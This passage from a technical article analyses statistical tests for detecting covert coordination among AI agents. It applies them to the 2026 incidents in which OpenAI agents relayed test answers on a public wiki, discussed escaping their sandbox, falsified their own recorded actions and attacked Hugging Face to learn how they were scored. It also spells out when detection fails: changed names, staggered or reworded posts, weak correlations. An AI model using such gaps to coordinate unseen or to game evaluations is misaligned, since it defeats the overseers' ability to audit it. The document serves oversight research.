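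The test works if the template's number of edges divided by its nuclear norm is at least a constant times √n. For a clique of k agents, the norm is 2(k − 1) and the ratio is k/4, so the test still detects cliques whose size is of order √n. For a star with k leaves, the ratio is √k/2, which is large enough only if the star includes a fixed fraction of all agents.

This test also does not require full knowledge of the shape. It needs only the template's nuclear norm and number of edges, and it works with any part of the template that satisfies the condition. If a group's core satisfies it, an auditor who is confident about the core but unsure about the peripheral members can test for the core alone.

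### Auditors who can see only some agents or pairs

Missing records raise the threshold most where a list helps most. If half the agents in the running example are invisible, a group of ten has about five visible members. The threshold for the list of 10,000 sets then rises from 0.023 to about 0.053. The pair test's threshold stays at about 0.19, since any two visible members are enough.

Sometimes the auditor can choose what to observe. *Detection of Correlations with Adaptive Sensing* (Castro, Lugosi and Savalle, 2018) studies an auditor who can take a fixed number of readings, each covering one agent in one round, and can use earlier readings to choose later ones. For groups of neighbours in a fixed order, the number of readings needed per agent hardly depends on n, whereas a plan fixed in advance needs a number that grows like log n. For arbitrary groups, the paper's guarantee for adaptive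 readings improves in some regimes, but the number it requires per agent still grows with log n.

The difference makes sense because, after a few rounds, an auditor can drop any listed group that looks ordinary. In the clique model, an agent's own record carries no information about whether it belongs to the group, so there is no simple way to decide whom to drop. In a variant where members have higher individual variances, Castro and colleagues find that the dependence on n nearly disappears for arbitrary groups too.

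Suppose one of 1,000 separate groups of ten agents has correlation 0.023, and the auditor can take 10 million readings. Reading every agent for 1,000 rounds, with a 1% false-alarm rate, detects the group about half the time. The auditor could instead read every agent for 100 rounds, drop the half of the groups with the lowest variance, read the rest for 200 rounds, and keep halving the groups and doubling the rounds for ten stages. Each stage uses about a million readings. The hidden group survives to the end about 87% of the time, and by then the auditor has so much data on the last few groups that false alarms are negligible.

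The drawback is that the ten stages take about 102,000 rounds. If agents set prices hourly, that is almost 12 years instead of six weeks. The approach also can't improve on a complete log that already exists. It is better suited to readings that cost money, such as running a probe or having someone read a transcript.

*Fundamental Limits of Query-Based Subgraph Detection* (2026) addresses the setting where the auditor can instead check only a limited number of pairs. One simple approach is to choose s agents at random and check every pair among them. If a clique of 200 is hidden among 10,000 agents, the sample contains about s/50 of its members. An exhaustive search can detect the clique only if this number exceeds 2 log₂ s, which requires sampling a little over 1,000 agents and checking 1% of all pairs. Fast methods need the number to be of order √s, which requires sampling about 2,500 agents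 and checking 6% of all pairs.

### Logs that do not share names

All the tests so far assume that the auditor knows which records belong to the same agent. If agents use different names on different platforms, the auditor has several logs with their rows in unrelated orders. Before looking for coordination across platforms, the auditor has to find out whether the logs contain the same agents and, if so, which rows match.

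The first task can be easy. Suppose two logs each record d features of the same n agents, and each agent's value for a feature in one log has correlation ρ with its value in the other. *Detection of Correlated Random Vectors* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2024) reviews results showing that a fast test detects the connection if ρ²d grows without limit, and that no test works if ρ²d shrinks to zero, whatever the number of agents.

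The value of n doesn't matter because the auditor can compare column totals. Shuffling the rows of a log leaves the total for each feature unchanged, and the two logs' totals also have correlation ρ. The auditor can therefore treat the d pairs of totals like d rounds from a single pair of agents. This becomes much less effective if the logs share only some agents. If 1,000 of 10,000 agents appear in both, the totals have correlation only ρ/10, and the auditor needs 100 times as many features.

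Matching individual rows takes more information, but additional logs help more than one might expect. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Shared information governs multi-view planted matching*, consider K logs of the same agents, in which each log records a weak common signal with its own noise. They measure the signal by

b = (sum of ρ² over all features) / log n.

Two logs alone can be matched only if b is above 2. With K logs, almost all the rows can be matched when b is above 4/K, and below that level no method matches a positive fraction of the rows in any pair of logs. Matching every row without error requires b above 4/(K − 1).

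A counting argument gives the first of these levels. Each pair of logs provides about (b/2) log n of information about whether two rows belong to the same agent. For a given row in one log, there are n candidates in another, so a single pair of logs needs (b/2) log n to exceed log n. With K logs, there are n^(K−1) ways to choose the other rows, which requires (K − 1) log n. But there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of logs to provide the information, so the requirement is

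[K(K − 1)/2] × (b/2) > K − 1, or b > 4/K.

For 10,000 agents and ρ = 0.1 for every feature, matching two logs requires about 1,840 features. With four logs, it takes 920 features per log to match almost all rows and about 1,230 to match every row. An auditor with 1,000 features could therefore match nearly every agent by using all four logs together, but would fail on every pair by comparing them two at a time.

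Wang and Hu's general method tests every combination of one row from each log, or 10¹⁶ combinations for four logs of 10,000 agents. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of logs but is hardly practical. For three or four logs with equal correlations, their faster method reaches the same threshold in time proportional to n² times the number of features, or a few hundred billion operations here. For five or more, the faster method needs b above 1, so additional logs no longer lower the requirement. They prove no general limit on fast methods, but they cite earlier low-degree evidence of a gap when the number of logs is large.

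The thresholds still hold when each agent appears in only a random selection of the logs. But the theory assumes the auditor knows how features in one log relate to features in another. Wang and Hu show that the thresholds change when that relation is an unknown rotation, which could happen if each platform records behaviour in its own way.

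## What the logs of the 2026 agent incidents show

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI coordinated on a large scale in two incidents, and both left logs that outsiders could study. The agents almost certainly communicated, so a good test should detect it in these logs. But a test result means little without a sound null model, and researchers can use the two incidents to test whether one can be built from real records.

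### The wiki and the message board

In the first incident, agents exchanged messages on DSEWiki, an almost disused German-language wiki for programmers. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts. They appeared over six weeks under some 3,700 self-given names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions in a row. Agents that reached a question early posted the answer, and agents that reached the same question later used it.

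A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, a day after addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki. Von Arx and Byrd told Reuters that they found the activity in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

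The second incident began inside OpenAI's systems in July. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files to an improvised shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

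Heavy traffic exposed an earlier round of this activity on 4 July, when agents overloaded an internal server and caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Within a day, some of the new agents were communicating again. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Nobody appears to have used a correlation test to find the agents in either incident.

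### Shuffling the names

Von Arx and colleagues published their data, which contains 14,591 revisions (saved edits) of 4,579 pages, made under 3,103 names. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) uses this data to test for coordination.

The test pairs up revisions of the same page that agents made within 24 hours of each other, and counts the pairs with two different names. If agents tend to gather on the same pages at the same time, this count should be higher than chance predicts. Murtuza estimates the count expected by chance with a permutation test, which shuffles the names at random among the revisions and counts again. Each shuffle changes only who made which revision, so the pages, the times and the number of revisions under each name stay the same. After 2,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of counts at least as extreme as the real one, with the real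 count included. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, which makes it attractive for real logs.

Murtuza's first version seemed to give strong evidence of coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005, but the result came from a mistake. The program had discarded every pair with the same name on both sides before the test, as one might when drawing a network of agents. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore had two different names. Shuffling could only lower that count, by putting the same name on both sides of some pairs.

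For example, suppose agent A saves a page twice in one day and agent B saves it once. The three revisions form three pairs, two of which have different names. A has two of the three revisions however the auditor shuffles the names, so the number of pairs with different names is always two and the page provides no evidence either way. But if the auditor discards the pair with A on both sides before shuffling, the count is two in the real log and only one in two of the three possible orders of the names. Coordination then seems to exceed chance, but only because the auditor discarded that pair.

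Murtuza got a p-value of 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Almost any large log would have given the same value. Murtuza noticed the problem only because the number of pairs with different names equalled the total number of pairs.

### The corrected test

The corrected version forms the pairs without looking at the names and checks for deviations in both directions. Its main run covers 606 agents with at least five revisions each and leaves out eight general pages. Of the 27,162 pairs, 24,052 had different names. This was fewer than expected by chance (p-value about 0.001), whereas coordination would have produced more. Agents tended to save a page several times in a row as they added links to it, so the same agent often made both revisions in a pair.

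| Minimum revisions per agent | Pairs | Pairs with different names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

The deviation was towards same-agent pairs at every cut-off. Murtuza suggests the percentage falls because busier agents return to their own pages more often. The p-value is 2/2,001 in all four rows. This is the smallest value the two-sided test can give with 2,000 shuffles, so the p-values don't show where the effect is strongest.

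The test could hardly have found coordination. If the 606 agents had all edited equally often, a random shuffle would put different agents in over 99.8% of the 27,162 pairs, leaving only about 40 same-agent pairs. Even a log with no same-agent pairs would therefore have only about 40 more different-agent pairs than expected by chance. The real log has 3,110 same-agent pairs. A page on which 30 agents each posted one answer would look like chance, because nearly all its pairs would still have different names after shuffling. Murtuza also warns that, with so many agents of similar size, the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

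The shuffle is also a poor model of agents that are not coordinating. It scatters each agent's revisions over all the pages and dates, but an agent working alone would probably save its own page several times in an afternoon. So rejecting this null model shows only that agents edit in sessions. An auditor could shuffle whole sessions instead of single revisions, but pages with many agents would still look like chance.

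Murtuza mentions a stricter method, the quadratic assignment procedure, as future work. It builds a matrix with one entry for each pair of agents, such as the number of pages they both edited, and reorders the rows and columns together. This keeps each agent's ties together, so the shuffled data preserve the dependence between pairs that share an agent. The procedure usually compares this matrix with a second one, and an auditor might use it to check whether agents with the same task edit the same pages more often than other agents do. A positive result could still be innocent, since the same task may lead agents to the same page independently.

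### Eight busy pages

The number of pairs on a page grows roughly with the square of its traffic. A hundred revisions of one page in a day make 4,950 pairs, but the same revisions spread evenly over ten pages make 450. When Murtuza added the eight general pages, among them the front page, the total rose from 27,162 pairs to 556,513. Those eight of the 2,655 pages accounted for 95% of the pairs, and the share of pairs with different names rose from 88.55% to 95.17%.

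Most agents that visit a wiki may edit its front page or its page for test edits, whether or not they coordinate. An auditor who included these pages in the analysis could easily mistake their traffic for that of a large coordinated group.

But discarding them loses evidence. The front page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, and the moderator restored it at least nine times after agents defaced it. Murtuza at first removed it from the whole analysis but later removed it only from the pair test and related network analyses. Deciding what to remove requires judging which pages innocent agents would edit anyway, and the log contains no innocent agents for comparison.

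### Reading the messages

The text of the posts gives much clearer evidence than their timing. Murtuza finds relay messages, which pass answers or progress reports to other agents, in 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions (31.6%) in the final data. A first search for general words such as "message", "send" and "reply" had found only 33. Murtuza then read a sample of posts and searched for the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", along with question numbers and sign-offs. All 132 flagged revisions in a check sample contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. False matches are therefore less of a worry, but the check doesn't measure how many messages the new search misses.

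These results are compatible with the pair test because that test ignores the text of the pages, as do the tests based on the shared-signal model. An agent can save its own page ten times in a row and leave answers for others in the text each time. METR could read most of the messages on the July board, although many were terse and full of abbreviations. An auditor who can read the channel hardly needs a correlation test to find out that it exists. The tests matter more when agents hide their messages or coordinate without any, and neither incident provides evidence about those cases.

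Murtuza's analysis also shows how easily processing errors can pass for findings. Agents using 53 names made 62 revisions that recreated pages the moderator had deleted, but the program at first found none of them because it searched for an event type that the data don't contain. It also failed to match any of 5,217 deletions to the pages' histories, because two files recorded page titles differently. After a correction, it matched 3,969. An early labelling rule put each revision in the first category that fitted, which left four rarer categories empty. An auditor who trusted these zeros would have concluded that the agents never tried to restore their messages.

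Murtuza reports that pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. This is weaker evidence that deletion discouraged the agents than such a small p-value would usually be. Moderators delete pages after someone has written on them, so activity would probably be higher beforehand even if deletion had no effect. The test also assumes that the deletions are independent, but nearly all the agents stopped on 22 June, which reduced activity on every page at once.

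The wiki is only one dataset, so it can't show how often aggregate tests miss coordination. Estimating that rate would take many logs, some from agents known to have coordinated and some from agents known to have worked alone. A different statistic might have detected the relay in this log, since the pair count could rise only slightly.

### Names, gaps and shared clocks

An auditor needs to know which records belong to the same agent, but agents on the wiki could type any name they chose, so one agent could use several names or share a name with others. Nolan writes that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

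Changing names weakens the tests. Suppose the 10,000 agents in the running example took new names every 100 rounds. Each name would have a record of 100 rounds instead of 1,000, and the pair test's threshold would rise from 0.19 to about 0.6. A single agent that used two names in the same rounds could look like a coordinated pair, because its two records might be strongly correlated.

An auditor couldn't use the published network address data to draw up a list of candidate groups. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which helps to identify the operator but doesn't separate the agents. The published data include a field for part of the address, but Murtuza found only five different values in it, each belonging to a single agent.

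Names on the July board were just as easy to copy. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys to prove who they were and signed 429 messages. METR could check the names independently only because it had the agents' transcripts, which record their actions and reasoning, as well as the board log. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and nearly all the rest to a likely agent. It concluded that a name usually referred to one agent.

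The amount of data per agent is also very uneven. The wiki names in Murtuza's final data averaged 4.4 revisions each, whereas the running example assumes 1,000 numbers from every agent. DSEWiki permanently saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and another wiki only those of more than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Agents also posted on other sites. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers later found activity before and after the period in their original report, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites. An agent that seems inactive on the wiki may have been posting on another site.

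A simple count of entries on the July board would mostly measure file transfers. METR's copy has about 1.2 million entries that begin with the agents' usual prefix, but 1,048,169 of them are fragments of 5,855 files. The average file takes up 179 entries, so an agent that shares one average-sized file looks as active as an agent that posts 179 messages. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified some of their own recorded actions. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to spot, but the null model assumes that agents can't edit the log at all.

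Timing also makes coordination harder to detect. Agents made about 13,000 of the wiki edits in the week from 16 June, so most agents that were active on the wiki were probably active at the same time. Their tasks also ran on a fixed schedule. In one example, agents believed they had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question and then a break of 43 minutes 30 seconds. Agents that started such a task together would tend to post together even if they never read each other's messages.

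In the July incident, OpenAI launched agents in large batches, and many of them stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some external process shut them down. Stopping together could by itself produce a very strong correlation. If two unconnected agents each posted about ten messages an hour at random times and both stopped halfway through the log, their hourly counts would have a correlation of about 0.83. An auditor who knew the running times could compare only the hours when both agents were running, but some of METR's transcripts seem to end too early.

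The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it hid known times and estimated them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. That is accurate enough for most hourly counts but not for a test that looks for agents acting within seconds of each other. Errors were larger where known times were sparse, and this check mostly didn't cover those periods.

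### The missing comparison group

Both datasets consist almost entirely of agents that used the message boards. The wiki data consist of posts that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to AI agents, plus the moderators' deletions. METR's largest set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had interacted with the July board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined in. Shuffling names within such a log therefore mostly compares coordinating agents with one another, not with independent ones.

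For the July incident, a better comparison group did exist. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments, and most of them never used the board. An auditor could use their logs to measure how much the actions of isolated agents resemble each other when the agents have the same models, tools and kind of task, and start at the same time. However, the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are like this. A fair control group would therefore need the same mix of possible and impossible tasks, and the auditor would have to check that its members hadn't communicated somewhere else.

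OpenAI would have to supply those logs. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days on its premises, worked with the datasets it provided and relied on AI agents to read most of them. Von Arx and colleagues had only the agents' public writing. The public wiki data alone are not enough to estimate how often a coordination test would falsely flag agents that worked independently.

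## Whether real audits are large enough for the gap to matter

The theorems about the gap apply as the number of agents grows without limit, but an auditor's log has a fixed size. In the running example of 10,000 agents and 1,000 rounds, the gap is only a factor of about two. To find a group of ten, the best efficient test needs a correlation of 0.19 and the full scan needs 0.079.

The theory suggests a much larger factor. For a group of k = √n agents among n in a long log, the eigenvalue test's threshold should be about √k times the scan's, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 members among 10,000 agents, that factor would be 10, but with the constants included the thresholds are 0.032 for the eigenvalue test and 0.026 for the scan, a factor of 1.2. With 1,000 members among a million agents, the predicted factor is 32 and the calculated one is about 1.5. The scan does badly in this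 larger case because it has to allow for about e^7,900 possible groups, and 1,000 rounds are too few to rule out chance correlations in that many.

A longer log brings the factor closer to the prediction, but only at very small correlations. With a million agents and a million rounds (114 years of hourly records), the thresholds for a group of 1,000 are 0.0010 and 0.00019. At that scale, a background correlation of one millionth between all agents would produce as large an eigenvalue as the group does.

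Running times for the planted clique are also hard to apply at a fixed size. The smallest clique in Kunisky and Mao's table of running times has 0.076√n vertices, or eight in a graph of 10,000. No test could detect it, because cliques more than twice that size appear by chance. Their matrix-multiplication method works for cliques as small as 0.33√n, or 33 vertices. An exhaustive search needs only about 22, because cliques of that size almost never appear by chance. (The general condition for templates, which gave 28, is stricter than necessary here.) For a graph of this size, the gap would therefore be a factor of 1.5. But the theorem holds only for large enough graphs, and the running time omits factors that could matter a great deal at 10,000 vertices.

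### A million agents

The gap is wider for 300 members among a million agents, again with 1,000 rounds. Here √(n/m) is 31.6, so the eigenvalue test needs a correlation of 31.6/299, or 0.106. There are about 10^1185 groups of 300, and the natural logarithm of that number is 2,730, so the scan needs

[2√2.73 + 2 × 2.73] / 299 ≈ 0.029,

or 0.025 with the sharper tail bound.

The pair test's formula gives 0.235, which is too high for a group this large. The group has 44,850 pairs, and the highest sample correlation among them will typically exceed ρ by about 0.13. The pair test should therefore detect about half of such groups at ρ = 0.10, much like the eigenvalue test. The sum test would miss the group even if its members were perfectly correlated.

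Correlations between about 0.03 and 0.10 are therefore inside the gap. The eigenvalue test would need 13 times as many rounds to detect a correlation of 0.029, or 18 months of hourly records instead of six weeks.

Platforms with this many agents exist, but their logs are short. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Far fewer agents were active. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors up to 8 February, or about seven posts each. With n = 38,830, that is less than log n, which is 10.6. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that in logs this short, a group is detectable only if its correlation is near-perfect or its size is much larger than √n.

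*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, an average of about 124 records each. If every agent had supplied one record in each of 124 rounds, the eigenvalue test would need a correlation of 0.39 to detect a group of 100, and the scan would need 0.19. The tests still differ by a factor of two, but much coordination would be too weak for either to detect. Real activity is also uneven, so many agents would have far fewer records than the average.

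### Computing power or a longer log

Between the pair test and the full scan, an auditor can search all sets of three, four or five agents. Ding and colleagues use this kind of search to detect weaker signals in exchange for a longer running time. The thresholds given earlier for such searches, 0.18 for triples and 0.14 for sets of four, are based on the scan's score, which includes each agent's own variance. Under the shared-signal model, those variances contain no information about the group and only add noise, so it works better to sum only the covariances between the agents in a set.

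For triples, treating this sum as normally distributed gives a threshold of 0.13. An exact tail bound raises it to 0.14, because the sum's upper tail is slightly heavier than a normal distribution's. For sets of four, both calculations give 0.11.

The table shows how long each search would take in the running example. The times assume a processor that does a trillion additions a second and has already computed the covariances. The last column gives the number of rounds the ordinary pair test would need to reach the same threshold.

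| Agents per set | Number of sets | Detectable ρ | Time to search | Rounds for the pair test to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.19 | under a second | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.14 | under a second | 1,900 |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.11 | 35 minutes | 2,800 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.10 | 3 months | 3,700 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.090 | 600 years | 4,500 |

Adding one agent to each set searched helps detection about as much as 900 more rounds, or five to six weeks of hourly records. Searching larger sets is clearly the better option up to sets of four, after which waiting for more records is quicker. The pair test's threshold falls like 1/√m, so four times as many rounds halve it to 0.096, slightly below the threshold for searching all sets of five.

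These thresholds are somewhat too high for an actual group of ten, because its highest-scoring set will score above its average set. At ρ = 0.1, the pair test should detect fewer than a tenth of such groups, while a search of all triples should detect most of them. A search of all sets of four should detect about half at ρ = 0.08, which is close to the full scan's limit. So in the running example, half an hour of computing nearly closes the gap for a group of ten.

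The gap doesn't matter for an audit of a million agents. Searching all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples of agents would take about four days and would detect about half of the correlated groups of 300 at ρ = 0.07. Searching all sets of four would take thousands of years.

Geneticists face a similar choice when they look for combinations of gene variants that together affect a disease. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) reports that in practice they search combinations of two to four variants. *Unlocking Personalized Healthcare on Modern CPUs/GPUs* (2022) reports exhaustive three-way searches on ordinary processors and graphics cards, but most of the earlier work it reviews stops at pairs.

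An auditor who can't wait for more rounds could try dividing each hourly round into four fifteen-minute ones. This provides four times as much useful data only if an agent's successive records are nearly independent and the group's correlation is as strong over fifteen minutes as over an hour. If the agents change their prices once a day, the extra records would add no new information.

### Simulated influence campaigns

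Whether an audit falls inside the gap also depends on how strongly coordinating agents are correlated (ρ). Nobody seems to have published a value of ρ for a covert group of AI agents, but researchers have simulated influence campaigns in which they know which agents are coordinating.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a social network modelled on X, with 50 agents all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Each run had 50 steps.

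The researchers ran each of three conditions three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five steps and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
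| Density of the operators' network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not given |
| Share of operators' re-shares that were of other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | not given |
| Similarity of the posts that two agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text that two agents wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Density is the share of possible links between operators that they used at least once, by commenting or re-sharing. It can't be converted to ρ, because it ignores timing and can only rise as a run gets longer. The second measure is easier to interpret, since an operator who re-shared other agents at random would choose a fellow operator 18% of the time. But it also lacks the data on joint behaviour over time needed to calculate a correlation. The hashtag makes it harder to interpret too, because operators searching for the hashtag would at first find only each other's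 posts.

The similarity of re-shared posts comes closest to a correlation if each post counts as a round, in which an agent either re-shares or doesn't. Suppose every agent re-shares a fraction p of all posts. Two independent agents then have a cosine similarity of p, and a similarity of c corresponds to a correlation of

(c − p) / (1 − p).

Taking the ordinary agents' 0.11 as p gives correlations of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.27 for the three conditions. These values are rough because the published similarities give more weight to rarely shared posts, some posts are more popular than others, and operators may re-share more often than ordinary users.

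If correlations in a real campaign were this high, the pair test could detect a group of ten among 10,000 agents with about 1,000 rounds, so the gap wouldn't matter. But these operators were not told to hide. Most of their similarity was also present when they knew only the goal, so it might come from ten copies of one model following the same prompt.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that revealing teammates' identities produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. According to their appendix, however, the prompt that revealed identities also included explicit instructions to coordinate, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of revealing identities alone.

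*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results. In it, the researchers argue that platforms could detect such campaigns from shared content and rapid mutual reinforcement, even when individual posts look genuine. The 2025 paper didn't test this, because it measured the behaviour of operators whose identities were already known. Searching for them would have been easy anyway, because 50 agents form only about 10 billion groups of ten, and an auditor could scan them all.

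*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger campaigns, with 1,000 operators among 10,000 civilians. A hidden manager sent the operators private guidance. The researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations for each of two campaign designs, with operators in only one run of each pair. They also did one larger run with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians. In the two main designs, about 49% of civilians had some interaction involving an operator. Civilians rarely passed material on, with average relay scores of 0.154 in one design and 0.002 in the other.

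The operators' coordinated-posting score was 1.000, its maximum, in every run of both designs, so it can't be used to measure how strong the coordination was or to estimate ρ. The design itself also creates a strong shared signal, because the operators publish no campaign material in the early phases and then all become free to do so at the same step.

Groups of this size are well outside the gap. With 1,000 operators among 11,000 agents and 1,000 rounds, the sum test could detect a correlation between the operators of only 0.0015. The auditor's difficulty would be getting the null model right, because a background correlation of about 0.00001 between all agents would raise the total by the same amount.

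### Quiet campaigns and realistic backgrounds

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) came closer to an audit by hiding model-written campaigns in real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels on the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, from March to August 2025. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or dropped the links. A detector that compares meaning across languages found loud campaigns but not quiet ones, and its false alarms were spread unevenly across channels with different political perspectives.

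A computer could quickly search all of the roughly 58 million sets of four channels, and even the 70 billion sets of six, so computing was not the obstacle here. Innocent channels also behave in ways that look coordinated. One in ten forwards happened within about two minutes of the original post, and on 13 June, when war broke out between Israel and Iran, the number of messages about the conflict was ten times the summer median.

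The researchers also put the campaigns into a simulated copy of the network, in which a language model wrote the ordinary messages too. Every detector failed there, because the background messages were about 40 times as similar in meaning as the real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat this as a flaw in the simulation. For an audit of AI agents it may be the more relevant result, since language models would also write most of the innocent agents' messages. (This is an inference, and agents from many developers with different jobs should be more varied than the simulated channels.)

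A group can coordinate strongly in a few rounds and still have a weak correlation over the whole log. If its members have a correlation of 0.5 in one round out of ten and act independently in the rest, their overall correlation is 0.05, which could keep a group of 300 among a million agents inside the gap. An auditor who knew which rounds mattered, such as those just before a vote, could test them separately. The correlation in those rounds would be ten times as high, while the threshold for the pair or eigenvalue test would rise by a factor of only about √10.

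### The limit in each kind of audit

The table applies these thresholds to seven audits, assuming 1,000 rounds unless otherwise stated and a correct null model except in the last row. "None" means an efficient test should find the group.

| Situation | Example | Binding limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 500 of 10,000 agents, ρ = 0.02 | None | The sum test needs 0.0054 |
| Small, strong group | 10 of 10,000 agents, ρ = 0.3 | None | The pair test needs 0.19 |
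| Small, weak group | 300 of a million agents, ρ = 0.05 | Computation | The scan needs 0.029 but is infeasible; the eigenvalue test would need about 4,500 rounds |
| Small, very weak group | 10 of 10,000 agents, ρ = 0.03 | Data | Even the full scan needs about 0.074 |
| Listed candidates | The same group, on a list of 10,000 sets | None | Scanning the list needs 0.023 |
| Short log | 10 of 185,000 agents, 124 rounds, ρ = 0.3 | Data | Even the full scan needs about 0.35 |
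| Unknown common cause | 500 of 10,000 agents, ρ = 0.02, with no record of who shares a model or prompt | Null model | The tests find the group but can't show whether it coordinated |
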